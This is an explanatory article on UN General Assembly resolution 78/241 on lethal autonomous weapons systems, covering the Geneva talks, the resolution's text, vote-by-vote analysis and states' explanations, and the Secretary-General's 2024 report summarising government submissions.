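# UN General Assembly Resolution 78/241 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (2023)

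## What the resolution says and why it was brought to the General Assembly

On 22 December 2023 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, "Lethal autonomous weapons systems", its first resolution devoted to weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. The United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) records 152 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions. Austria led the states that proposed the resolution, and the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, had approved the draft on 1 November.

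In the two-page resolution, the General Assembly asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to gather the views of governments and others in a report, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. It did not ban any weapons or place any duties on states. Austria and its partners proposed these modest steps after nearly ten years of talks in Geneva, where states had agreed on little more than general principles.

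### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, has a working definition of an autonomous weapons system (AWS) that a number of states share. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an AWS as a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. This creates much of the legal difficulty, because a commander has to judge in advance whether every strike the system might make would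 be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active.

A weapon can meet this definition without any artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, as do some defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. A drone that steers itself but fires only at a target its operator has picked does not meet it, nor does software that recommends targets to commanders. Militaries mostly use today's systems against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can step in. The ICRC worries that militaries are loosening these limits.

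States had not agreed on a definition when the Assembly voted, and UN News (2025) reported in May 2025 that there was still no internationally accepted one. By December 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss the subject in Geneva, had provisionally accepted a definition. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This is close to the ICRC's wording, but the group accepted it on the understanding that nothing was settled until everything was. Two months earlier, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) had listed the definition among the main points still in dispute.

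### The talks in Geneva

The GGE belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties restrict or ban particular weapons by adding protocols to it. Protocol IV, for example, prohibits blinding laser weapons, and states agreed on it before such weapons were in wide use. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often have that precedent in mind.

Talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) dates to May 2014, began as meetings of experts. In 2016, the parties decided to establish the GGE to build on that work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) comes from these talks.

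The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch considers this the main reason for the lack of results, and writes that a handful of major military powers repeatedly used the rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty. It co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots and wants such a treaty, so its account is partisan. But the Arms Control Association describes the same division, with many states calling for binding limits while states that were building autonomy into their weapons, including Russia and the United States, resisted and proposed a looser "code of conduct". Defenders of the consensus rule point out that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons programmes in the talks.

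The group reached only general agreements. In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. The first is that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to these weapons. Others keep responsibility with humans, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and the last describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for dealing with the subject. In May 2023 the group agreed on a report that went a little further, concluding that states must not use such weapons where they cannot do so in accordance with humanitarian law, and should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Most of this restates existing law. The group did not recommend that states begin negotiating a treaty.

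### Why Austria went to New York

Austria had tested the First Committee as a venue a year earlier, when its delegate read out the 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on 21 October 2022. The signatories acknowledged that turning progress in the CCW into concrete outcomes had "proven difficult". They also saw views converging on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. They said it was necessary for human beings to exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" over the use of weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea all signed. *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, a civil society group that follows the talks, attributes their support to the drafting, in which Austria stressed common ground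 and did not try to resolve the contentious issues.

Several conferences followed outside the CCW. The Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on military uses of artificial intelligence in February 2023. Costa Rica hosted a regional meeting the same month, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Luxembourg held a conference in April. Fifteen Caribbean states endorsed their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago in September. These meetings could not adopt global rules, but they brought in governments that had played little part in the Geneva talks.

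The Secretary-General supplied a date. In July 2023 Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a United Nations policy brief with recommendations to member states. One of them was to conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument. It was to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. This is where the 2026 target comes from. It was Guterres's recommendation, and no body of states had adopted it. On 5 October 2023, days before Austria submitted its draft, Guterres repeated the date together with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. Their appeal, published as the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, contains the main legal argument for a treaty. Existing law already restricts all weapons, they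 wrote, but without a specific agreement states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to autonomous ones. (The date now looks lost: the Geneva talks of November 2026 ended, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), without a firm commitment to binding rules.)

Austria explained its reasons at a consultation in Geneva on 20 September 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots (2023), its ambassador told other delegations that technology was advancing faster than the international discussions and that a resolution would give the discussions renewed impetus. The Stop Killer Robots campaign made a blunter case for going to the Assembly in *5 reasons why* (2023), based on ten years of talks "without concrete outcomes" in the CCW.

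Unlike the CCW, the Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot block a text. Every UN member also belongs to it, whereas the CCW had 125 parties in 2022, which left roughly 70 UN members without a full say in Geneva. Human Rights Watch also argued that talks under the Assembly's auspices could take up matters the Geneva talks had neglected, such as ethics, human rights law, proliferation and the risk of an arms race. The weakness of the plan is that a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of the states that build these weapons but cannot make those states join a treaty.

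Human Rights Watch counts 42 co-sponsors besides Austria, which matches the UN's own catalogue. The draft of 12 October, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), listed 27 states including Austria, and 16 more signed on later. Most of the co-sponsors are small and middle-sized countries from Europe, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council co-sponsored the resolution, although three of them had joined the 2022 statement.

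### The preamble

*Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) gives the UN General Assembly's reasons for the resolution in nine preambular paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, "in particular" the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. The 2019 guiding principles refer to the Charter and humanitarian law but not to human rights law. The paragraph leaves open whether existing law is enough, the point on which supporters and opponents of a treaty disagree.

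In the next three paragraphs, the Assembly sets out the benefits and dangers of new technologies. They "hold great promise" for human welfare and could in some circumstances help to protect civilians in conflict, but they also raise serious concerns from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives". Both passages come almost word for word from the 2022 joint statement. In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly goes beyond that statement and expresses concern that autonomous weapons could harm global and regional stability by setting off an arms race, lowering the threshold for conflict, and spreading to armed groups as well as states.

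In the fifth paragraph, the Assembly welcomes the "ongoing and valuable work" of the GGE in Geneva and underlines the "significant progress" in its discussions, which is warmer language than many of the resolution's supporters used elsewhere. In the last four paragraphs, it acknowledges work done outside the CCW: a Human Rights Council resolution of October 2022 on new military technologies, the four conferences of 2023, the contributions of UN bodies, the ICRC, civil society, academia and industry, and the Secretary-General's efforts in the new agenda for peace. The drafters worded this last acknowledgement carefully, recognising his efforts "to address the issue" without mentioning a treaty or the year 2026.

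### The four operative paragraphs

In paragraph 1 the Assembly stresses the "urgent need" for the international community to address the challenges and concerns that autonomous weapons systems raise, and to keep improving its understanding of them. By adding "in particular through" the GGE, the Assembly acknowledges the Geneva group as the principal forum but leaves room for work elsewhere.

In paragraph 2, the core of the resolution, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The request covers ways to address the concerns these weapons raise from the five perspectives in the preamble, and "the role of humans in the use of force". The Secretary-General is to submit a substantive report reflecting the full range of views, with the submissions annexed, to the Assembly's seventy-ninth session, which opened in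 September 2024. Any UN member could contribute, whether or not it had joined the CCW.

Paragraph 3 also requires the Secretary-General to invite the views of international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to include them in their original language in the annex to the report. It does not mention including these views in the body of the report.

In paragraph 4 the Assembly decides to include an item entitled "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the provisional agenda of its next session.

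The terms change from one paragraph to another:

| Wording | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| "autonomous weapons systems" (once "autonomous weapon systems") | Preambular paragraphs 1, 4, 8 and 9; operative paragraph 1 |
| "autonomy in weapons systems" | Preambular paragraph 3 |
| "lethal autonomous weapons systems" | The title; the GGE's name in preambular paragraph 5 and operative paragraph 1; operative paragraphs 2 and 4 |

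Read literally, the resolution's statement about law and its warning about an arms race cover all autonomous weapons, but its request for views covers only lethal ones. The resolution does not explain this difference, and states disagree on whether "lethal" belongs in the name. The ICRC's definition is not limited to lethal weapons, so it includes an autonomous weapon that destroys an unmanned radar station without killing anyone.

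### What the drafters left out

The resolution does not define the weapons it concerns, ban them, impose a moratorium on developing or using them, or call for negotiations on a treaty. Stop Killer Robots celebrated the vote in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), but acknowledged that the text "does not go far enough to call for negotiations". The resolution also omits the 2022 statement's two-tier approach and its assertion that human control is necessary, keeping only a request for views on "the role of humans". The most likely explanation is that the sponsors wanted as many votes as possible.

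The Assembly neither urged talks on a binding ban on autonomous weapons nor set up a working group on them, though it can go further when its members want to. In the same session, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts*, it called on all states not to use radiological weapons and urged the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to take up talks on a binding ban. It also set up its own working group on threats in outer space.

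### Legal force, and in what sense it was the first

Under Articles 10 and 11 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss disarmament and make recommendations to states, but it cannot legislate for them, so governments that voted for resolution 78/241 took on no obligation. However, the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that an Assembly resolution may provide evidence of a rule of international law, depending on its content and the conditions of its adoption. Only the opening paragraph of 78/241, on the law that applies, could provide such evidence. The ICRC cites that paragraph as echoing what the CCW parties had affirmed in 2019.

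Inside the United Nations, however, "requests" in paragraphs 2 and 3 is in effect an instruction, because Article 98 of the Charter requires the Secretary-General to perform the functions that the Assembly entrusts to the office. The Assembly also controls its own agenda and the organisation's budget. It dealt with most of the First Committee's drafts on 4 December, but the final vote on this one came seven weeks after the committee's because the Assembly postponed it and five others so that its budget committee could look at the cost. Paragraph 4 also took effect. Resolution 78/241 had come under the broad heading "General and complete disarmament", but a year later the follow-up resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), came under a sub-item named after the weapons.

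Resolution 78/241 was the General Assembly's first specifically on autonomous weapons, and the First Committee's list marks it "NEW". The Assembly also adopts a resolution each year on the CCW, the convention under which the Geneva talks take place. Poland sponsored the 2023 CCW resolution, and it appears from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that its main purpose was to urge more states to join the convention and its protocols. That resolution passed without a vote, while delegations asked for separate votes on 11 of the 13 paragraphs in Austria's draft of 78/241 before they voted on the whole.

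## How states voted, and the reasons they gave

Member states voted on Austria's draft in the First Committee and then in the plenary, which adopts resolutions. The draft passed easily both times, with 12 fewer votes in favour in the plenary.

| | First Committee, 1 November 2023 | Plenary, 22 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 164 | 152 |
| Against | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
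| Abstaining | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 11: the same eight, with Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan |
| No recorded vote | 16 | 26 |

### Why the total fell

Yes votes fell from 164 in November to 152 on 22 December, mostly because 13 states that had supported the draft have no vote recorded in the UN General Assembly's December roll-call: the Bahamas, Belize, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. Two more supporters, Madagascar and South Sudan, abstained. Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in November, now voted yes. Gambia had already told the secretariat that it had meant to vote yes in November. These changes account for the whole drop (164 − 15 + 3 = 152). No state went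 from yes to no, and Niger went from no to abstention.

The date probably explains most of the missing votes. The plenary took up the draft on the Friday afternoon before Christmas, and the other four First Committee texts it voted on that day each lost between 8 and 12 yes votes, according to the United Nations' list of the session's drafts. By contrast, most of the texts put to the vote on 4 December gained support after the committee stage. Yes votes for the resolution on cluster munitions, for example, rose from 139 to 148.

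The UN General Assembly (2023) record of the December meeting also supports this. The Bahamas, Saint Kitts and Nevis and Sierra Leone all voted on a text about verifying nuclear disarmament earlier that afternoon, but cast no vote on autonomous weapons. Timor-Leste told the secretariat afterwards that it had meant to support two of the draft's paragraphs. South Sudan's abstention may have little to do with its view of these weapons, since it also abstained on four other texts that day. Votes in favour recovered a year later, when the UN General Assembly adopted the follow-up resolution with 166.

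### The votes on single paragraphs

Before each vote on the whole text, states voted separately on whether to keep 11 of its 13 paragraphs. The committee's chair did not say which delegation had asked for these separate votes. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Paragraph | Subject | Committee | Plenary | Against in the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
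| Preambular 1 | International law applies | 148-1-12 | 139-1-12 | India |
| Preambular 3 | Concerns about new military technology | 151-0-11 | 139-0-12 | None |
| Preambular 4 | Arms race and stability | 149-1-13 | 137-1-14 | India |
| Preambular 6 | Human Rights Council resolution | 148-5-8 | 137-5-9 | Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Preambular 7 | Conferences outside the CCW | 147-4-11 | 136-4-12 | Belarus, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
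| Preambular 8 | Work of UN bodies, the ICRC, civil society and others | 152-0-12 | 140-0-13 | None |
| Preambular 9 | The Secretary-General's efforts | 152-0-13 | 138-0-14 | None |
| Operative 1 | Urgent need to act, in particular through the GGE | 154-0-12 | 140-0-13 | None |
| Operative 2 | Request for the report | 150-0-16 | 139-0-14 | None |
| Operative 3 | Views of organisations, civil society, science and industry | 152-3-9 | 139-3-10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
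| Operative 4 | Item on the next session's agenda | 154-3-9 | 140-3-10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |

No state voted against the request for a report. Russia, Belarus and Mali abstained on it, but opposed the invitation to outside organisations and the new agenda item. India voted against the resolution as a whole, but did not oppose any of its four operative paragraphs. It voted against paragraphs only in the preamble, and was the only state to oppose those on international law and on the risk of an arms race.

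No delegation asked for a separate vote on the paragraph about the benefits of new technologies or on the one praising the GGE's work.

Some states voted differently on individual paragraphs than on the whole resolution. The United Arab Emirates supported all four operative paragraphs and then abstained on the resolution. Poland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraphs about military technology, the arms race and the Secretary-General's efforts. Niger abstained on all 11 paragraphs in the committee and then voted against the text. Its abstention in December is more consistent with its votes on the paragraphs than its vote against the text was.

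### Russia and India

Seventeen delegations explained their votes on the draft at the committee's meeting, according to the verbatim record (UN General Assembly, 2023). Eleven voted yes, four abstained, and Russia and India voted no.

Russia spoke before the vote and made the broadest case against the draft. It called the GGE the "only and best forum" because it includes the states that research and develop these weapons and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. It argued that the sponsors meant to move the discussion to the United Nations, which would undermine the GGE and divide states. Russia also argued that existing international law applies fully to these weapons and needs no updating, and rejected both a treaty and a moratorium.

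Russia's remaining complaint was that the sponsors had written only about risks and had given too much weight to human rights and ethics. It said autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators and are useful in defence, against terrorists and against mines. The complaint is partly unfair, since the preamble mentions the promise of new technologies, but the resolution does not mention any military advantage of autonomous weapons themselves.

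India, in a shorter and narrower statement, also preferred the CCW, as a place to balance military necessity against humanitarian needs, and said that parallel mandates would duplicate effort and resources. It wanted the GGE to develop common understandings first, especially on definitions. It said that widening the discussion beyond "lethal" systems, or raising ideas that states had not agreed on, such as regional stability, would not help. That last objection explains its vote against the arms race paragraph, which refers to regional stability. India did not say why it opposed the paragraph on international law, but it may have objected to the mention of human rights law there, since it also voted against the reference to the Human Rights Council. Unlike Russia, India did not say in this statement that it opposed a treaty.

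Belarus, Mali and Niger gave no explanation at the November meeting, but Belarus and Mali voted as Russia did on all 11 paragraphs. At the December meeting, the Assembly's president reminded delegations to explain a vote only once, either in committee or in plenary, unless their vote had changed. No delegation spoke before voting on this draft began.

### The states that abstained

China also preferred the CCW, but its position differed from Russia's. It told the committee that it supported negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons systems "when the conditions are right", meaning after states had reached a common understanding on matters such as definition. It said it abstained because new discussions in the General Assembly would harm the existing process in Geneva, and because the sponsors had confused "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems",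 which China regards as different concepts. China supported only one of the 11 paragraphs, the one on concerns about new military technology.

Israel shared both of these objections. It warned that dropping lethality would slow progress by widening the debate too far. But it considered humanitarian law a sufficient framework for any future use of these weapons and did not call for a new ban. It wanted states to move cautiously because their understanding of the technology could change.

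Türkiye said that weapons without meaningful human control were undesirable and conflicted with humanitarian law. It argued that no new law was therefore needed, because the Geneva Conventions already prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. It also said that a treaty without an agreed definition might be "open to abuse", and it did not want restrictions to hamper access to civilian technologies such as sensors, robotics and computer vision. It proposed a code of conduct and confidence-building measures instead.

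Iran had different objections. It said that the draft did not clearly define its subject and that human rights did not belong in a First Committee text. It would not endorse a conference that had deliberately excluded some member states, and it thought regional meetings were out of place in a global document. It said that the GGE should concentrate on the CCW's parties and not extend its reach, so it was not asking for the subject to stay in Geneva on everyone's behalf. This sounds like a complaint about giving a treaty body with limited membership a global role.

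The other four abstaining states gave no reasons in the committee. Saudi Arabia and Syria spoke that day, but only about other drafts, and North Korea and the United Arab Emirates did not speak in explanation of vote.

Human Rights Watch notes that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye have all invested heavily in military artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. A wish to avoid limits on these weapons is a plausible motive, but it cannot fully explain their votes, because the United States has also built autonomy into its weapons and voted yes.

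### Support with conditions

Many states voted yes with reservations. The United States said that parts of the text could have been improved, but that it was pleased to support the resolution because the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the GGE's work. It said it would not support a parallel process or any other effort to weaken the GGE's central role, and that the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Australia took the same position, sometimes in nearly the same words.

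The United States and Australia preferred draft articles that they had submitted to the GGE in March 2023 with Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These articles would spell out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and what states should do to comply with it. Both countries said that this work had to come before any treaty negotiations.

Japan, which also co-wrote the articles, welcomed Austria's draft and hoped the report would supply "new inputs" to the discussions in Geneva, which it still considered the best place to make rules. Poland was satisfied because the text tied the subject to the GGE, and it thought other forums often lacked the technical and diplomatic capacity to deal with it. South Korea called the GGE the "central and unique forum" and said an "arbitrary deadline" would not help. Austria's draft contained no deadline, so South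 Korea was probably referring to the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026.

South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph requesting a report, saying that the CCW parties had already made their views clear and that the report would cost a substantial amount. The Republic of the Congo, Lesotho and Namibia voted the same way without explaining why. Because of these four abstentions, the paragraph had more abstentions than any other in the committee, although no state voted against it.

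The 152 yes votes show agreement on collecting and discussing views, but not on negotiating a treaty. Some of these states were ready to negotiate one, while the United States and Australia voted yes but said it was too early. Human Rights Watch read more into the wide support, taking it as a sign that governments were ready to act and should move on to a treaty without delay.

### The case for hearing every state

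Supporters mainly answered the complaint about duplication by saying that the Assembly could hear from states outside the CCW. Indonesia called the draft a crucial step towards a dialogue that included those states. Argentina made the same point and hoped that the resolution would give the discussions new momentum. It considered the two forums compatible and recalled that it had itself proposed a binding protocol to the CCW.

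Pakistan voted for the draft and for every paragraph in it, although it agreed with much of what the critics said about the CCW. It wanted the GGE to continue and to develop a new protocol with prohibitions and regulations. But it also thought that military uses of artificial intelligence were too large a problem for one body, and that other parts of the UN could play a complementary role if they avoided duplication.

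Brazil, which had chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, gave a more qualified version of the argument. It thought the group might benefit from the views of a wider audience, but noted that the GGE is less closed than its name suggests, since observer states, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations take an active part in its discussions. Taking the issue to the General Assembly in New York therefore widened participation less than some supporters implied. Still, observers in Geneva can speak but leave the decisions to the convention's parties, and a small government may never send anyone, whereas a written request from the Secretary-General reaches every government.

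Egypt was the least patient with the GGE talks in Geneva, calling their progress "quite minimal". It blamed states that resisted binding rules because they believed they could keep their dominance in these technologies. It argued that states should draw up such rules under UN auspices, and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all UN members, as one place to continue. Brazil described the same division more neutrally, saying that some states feared technology would outpace diplomacy and wanted a direct route to a treaty, while others hoped to develop the weapons and preferred to learn what the weapons could do before accepting limits.

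### Did the draft bypass Geneva?

The General Assembly kept the GGE as the main channel and created no new negotiating body, so the text does not support the claim that Austria was taking the subject away from the group. Türkiye thanked the sponsors for amending the draft to emphasise the CCW's role, but still saw a risk of a "parallel and competing process".

That fear had some basis. The Assembly asked for the report "for further discussion by Member States" and gave the subject its own agenda item, so a second discussion in New York was certain to follow. Some supporters wanted it to lead further, and Egypt said so openly. Russia's votes partly match this concern, since it opposed the agenda item but not the paragraph naming the GGE. Its objection makes more sense as a prediction of where the resolution would lead than as a description of what the resolution did.

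The draft did not stop the talks in Geneva in the short term. On 17 November, between the two votes, the CCW parties agreed that the GGE would meet for up to 20 days over the following two years. Its task was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

States that wanted the main work to stay in the CCW in Geneva split on the vote. The United States, Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Pakistan voted yes, while China, India and Israel did not. They disagreed on whether a report and a debate in the Assembly would help the CCW's work or compete with it.

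### "Lethal", and whether existing law is enough

The sponsors used "lethal" inconsistently, as the critics said. India, China and Israel feared this would widen the subject before states had agreed on its limits. None of the supporters who explained their votes answered this point, although they could have cited the ICRC's broader definition.

Asking for a definition first is reasonable in principle, because states need to know what a treaty would cover. But in a body that works by consensus, it also lets any party delay the rules by withholding agreement on the definition. The Assembly was only asking for opinions, and states hardly needed an agreed definition to give them, since they could include their own in their replies.

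States disagreed more deeply over whether existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Russia, Israel and Türkiye thought it was. The United States and Australia wanted to clarify how it applies before considering anything binding. China, Pakistan, Argentina and Egypt favoured new binding rules, although China wanted agreement on basic concepts first. Egypt's delegate argued that even if an algorithm could work out what humanitarian law allows, "it can never determine what is ethical", so decisions to kill or harm people must not be left to it.

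Russia, Israel and Türkiye all told the committee that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, yet they abstained on the first preambular paragraph, which affirms that international law does. They probably abstained because the paragraph mentions human rights law and refers to all autonomous weapons systems. Russia had objected to the emphasis on human rights, and Israel and Türkiye to the departure from the agreed term. This disagreement over which law applies, and to which weapons, complicates the argument that existing law is sufficient.

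## The Secretary-General's report of 2024

On 1 February 2024, at the Assembly's request, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a note to all member and observer states asking for their views on autonomous weapons. It also wrote to international organisations, the ICRC, civil society groups, scientists and companies. It printed the replies that arrived by 25 May and said it would post later ones on its website.

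The result is A/79/88, a 179-page UN General Assembly document. The Secretary-General's report takes up the first 19 pages, including the table of contents, and the replies take up the rest. The document is dated 1 July 2024, but Guterres released an advance copy only on 6 August, according to Stop Killer Robots' *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report* (2024). One print has a production stamp of 5 August, and the copy in the UN library has one of 19 August.

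Some of the printed replies are shortened. Australia's is little more than a list of headings with a link to the full text, and the United States thanked the Secretary-General for posting its full submission online.

### Counting the replies

Published accounts of the report give different totals for the submissions. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, report submissions from 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 91 submissions, 58 of them from states, groups of states and international organisations. Human Rights Watch's figures reconcile the two accounts, with 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. The UN printed only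 75 of the 91 submissions.

| Replies from | Printed in the annexes | Counted by the campaigners, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | 43 | 49 |
| Groups of states and international organisations | 3 | 9 |
| The ICRC and civil society | 29 | 33 |
| Total | 75 | 91 |

Much of the gap comes from six states that are in the campaigners' count but have no separate entry in the annex: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil, Chile, El Salvador, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago. They presumably missed the cut-off for replies.

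The two counts also differ on joint texts. The UN printed three as separate entries: a communiqué by 22 Ibero-American states, a submission by 14 states that want a new CCW protocol, and the European Union's reply. Automated Decision Research added a declaration by Caribbean states and three conference texts that the UN had printed inside the replies of Austria, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone. The last two entries in its count are probably late submissions from a UN special rapporteur and an African human rights commission, which it mentions in an endnote.

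The figure of 73 refers to countries, many of which took part only through joint texts. The printed replies come from 60 states, or 70 including those that put their names to the summary of Austria's April 2024 conference in Vienna. Late replies from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Lebanon, and Trinidad and Tobago would bring the total to 73, but neither Human Rights Watch nor Klare and Liang list the countries they counted.

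### How the summary works

The UN secretariat condensed the states' replies into 84 paragraphs without attributing any view to a particular state. It used undefined phrases such as "many States", "several States" and "the view was expressed" to indicate how much support a view had. It included the views of the ICRC and civil society only in the annex, as the resolution allowed.

The replies show which states expressed some of the views that the summary leaves anonymous. China warned against using these weapons to seek "absolute military superiority and hegemony", and Russia claimed that the weapons avoid errors caused by an operator's mental state or religious beliefs.

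The phrases are a poor guide to how much support a view had. The secretariat used "many States" for only four positions:

- Humans should keep control over the use of force.
- The GGE is the appropriate forum.
- The two-tier approach is the right one.
- States should prohibit systems that operate completely outside human control or cannot comply with humanitarian law.

The report used "several States" both for those that wanted to negotiate a treaty and for those that saw no need for one, but the first group was much larger. It introduced its list of possible military benefits with "the view was expressed", although Russia, India, Israel and the United States all argued that the technology could improve compliance with humanitarian law or make attacks more accurate.

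That list takes up one paragraph, while concerns and legal questions take up 34. Russia had complained in the First Committee that Austria's draft focused on risks. It could fairly have made the same complaint about the summary, although most of the replies also focused on risks.

### What states wrote about definitions, control and the forum

States disagreed on whether they needed an agreed definition before negotiating. Several thought that a definition could emerge while they worked out specific prohibitions. Several also wanted to exclude existing air and missile defence systems because these are defensive and follow fixed rules, unlike systems that work with probabilities.

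The State of Palestine was concerned about a loophole in definitions that cover only weapons that act "without human intervention". A manufacturer could avoid such a definition by adding a button for an operator to press without thinking. Palestine proposed that such "nominal human input" should not count as intervention, and according to the summary, several states agreed that it was not enough.

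Supporters of the resolution used their written submissions to answer the objection about the word "lethal", which none of them had addressed when explaining their votes. Austria argued that the word has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. Costa Rica added that lethality depends on how a force uses a weapon, not on the weapon's design. China continued to insist on including the word.

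States said that human control would require a commander or operator to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the ability to limit its targets, area and time of use, and a way to interrupt it or switch it off. The summary also included the view that no single standard could suit every case.

Many states considered the GGE the right place for the subject, and Automated Decision Research found that 27 of the 58 submissions called the CCW the preferable or appropriate forum. Several states warned that parallel talks could lead to fragmentation. Others saw advantages in wider participation. Singapore, which had joined the CCW only in March 2024, supported the GGE but valued the Secretary-General's request because it reached states outside the convention. Costa Rica wanted a UN mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Malawi suggested that the Assembly consider starting negotiations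 that year.

### How many wanted a treaty

According to Automated Decision Research, 35 of the 58 submissions clearly supported negotiating a legally binding instrument. It found that 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation, so at least 12 favoured rules without clearly favouring a treaty. Thirty-six supported a standard of human control.

These figures count documents, and some states submitted or joined more than one. Costa Rica sent its own reply and also joined the Ibero-American communiqué, the protocol proposal and the Vienna summary. According to Automated Decision Research's summaries, about 30 of the 49 individual states favoured a binding instrument and eight opposed one: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the others had not declared a position.

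Some of these labels are debatable. Automated Decision Research describes Italy as undeclared, but Italy called in its reply for prohibitions and regulations in a new CCW protocol, which would be binding. It describes India as opposed, but India did not reject a treaty in its reply and referred to a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature".

About three-quarters of UN members sent no reply of their own, and states that want a treaty had more reason to send one. Most of the states that replied support a treaty, but the tally is weak evidence of what the UN's membership as a whole supports.

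### Six states compared

Of the four states that voted against the resolution, Russia and India have replies in the annex, but Belarus and Mali do not. China and Israel, which had abstained, also replied. Iran and Türkiye, which had explained their abstentions at length in the First Committee, did not. Madagascar had abstained in December but endorsed the Vienna summary, which calls for a treaty.

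| State | Is existing humanitarian law enough? | Human control | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | No, although it applies in full | States should ensure "meaningful human control" | A treaty by 2026 |
| China | "Considerable uncertainty" | Artificial intelligence should always remain under human control | Agree on definitions in the CCW, then consider a treaty banning "unacceptable" systems |
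| India | Does not say; military use must comply with it | Needed to uphold the law | Build on the GGE's 2023 conclusions and avoid parallel talks |
| Israel | Yes | Not a legal requirement in itself | Discuss in the GGE how the law applies |
| Russia | Yes; no convincing case for new limits | Important, but each state should choose the form | Agree on a working definition in the GGE and exchange views voluntarily |
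| United States | It already provides the applicable prohibitions and restrictions | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" instead | An instrument from the GGE by 2026, of a kind still to be settled |

Russia was the most opposed to new rules, calling even non-binding "rules of conduct" premature. Its proposed definition covers only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition", which could leave out mines and loitering munitions. It accepted that humans should have control, but said this could be indirect and "an upper-level control system" could intervene in place of an operator. This would make human control a weak safeguard, because that system might itself be a machine.

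In the UN's English version of its reply, Russia "welcomes" the resolution, although it had told the First Committee it would vote against it, according to the UN record. In Russia's own unofficial translation, it only "notes" the adoption, which is more consistent with its vote.

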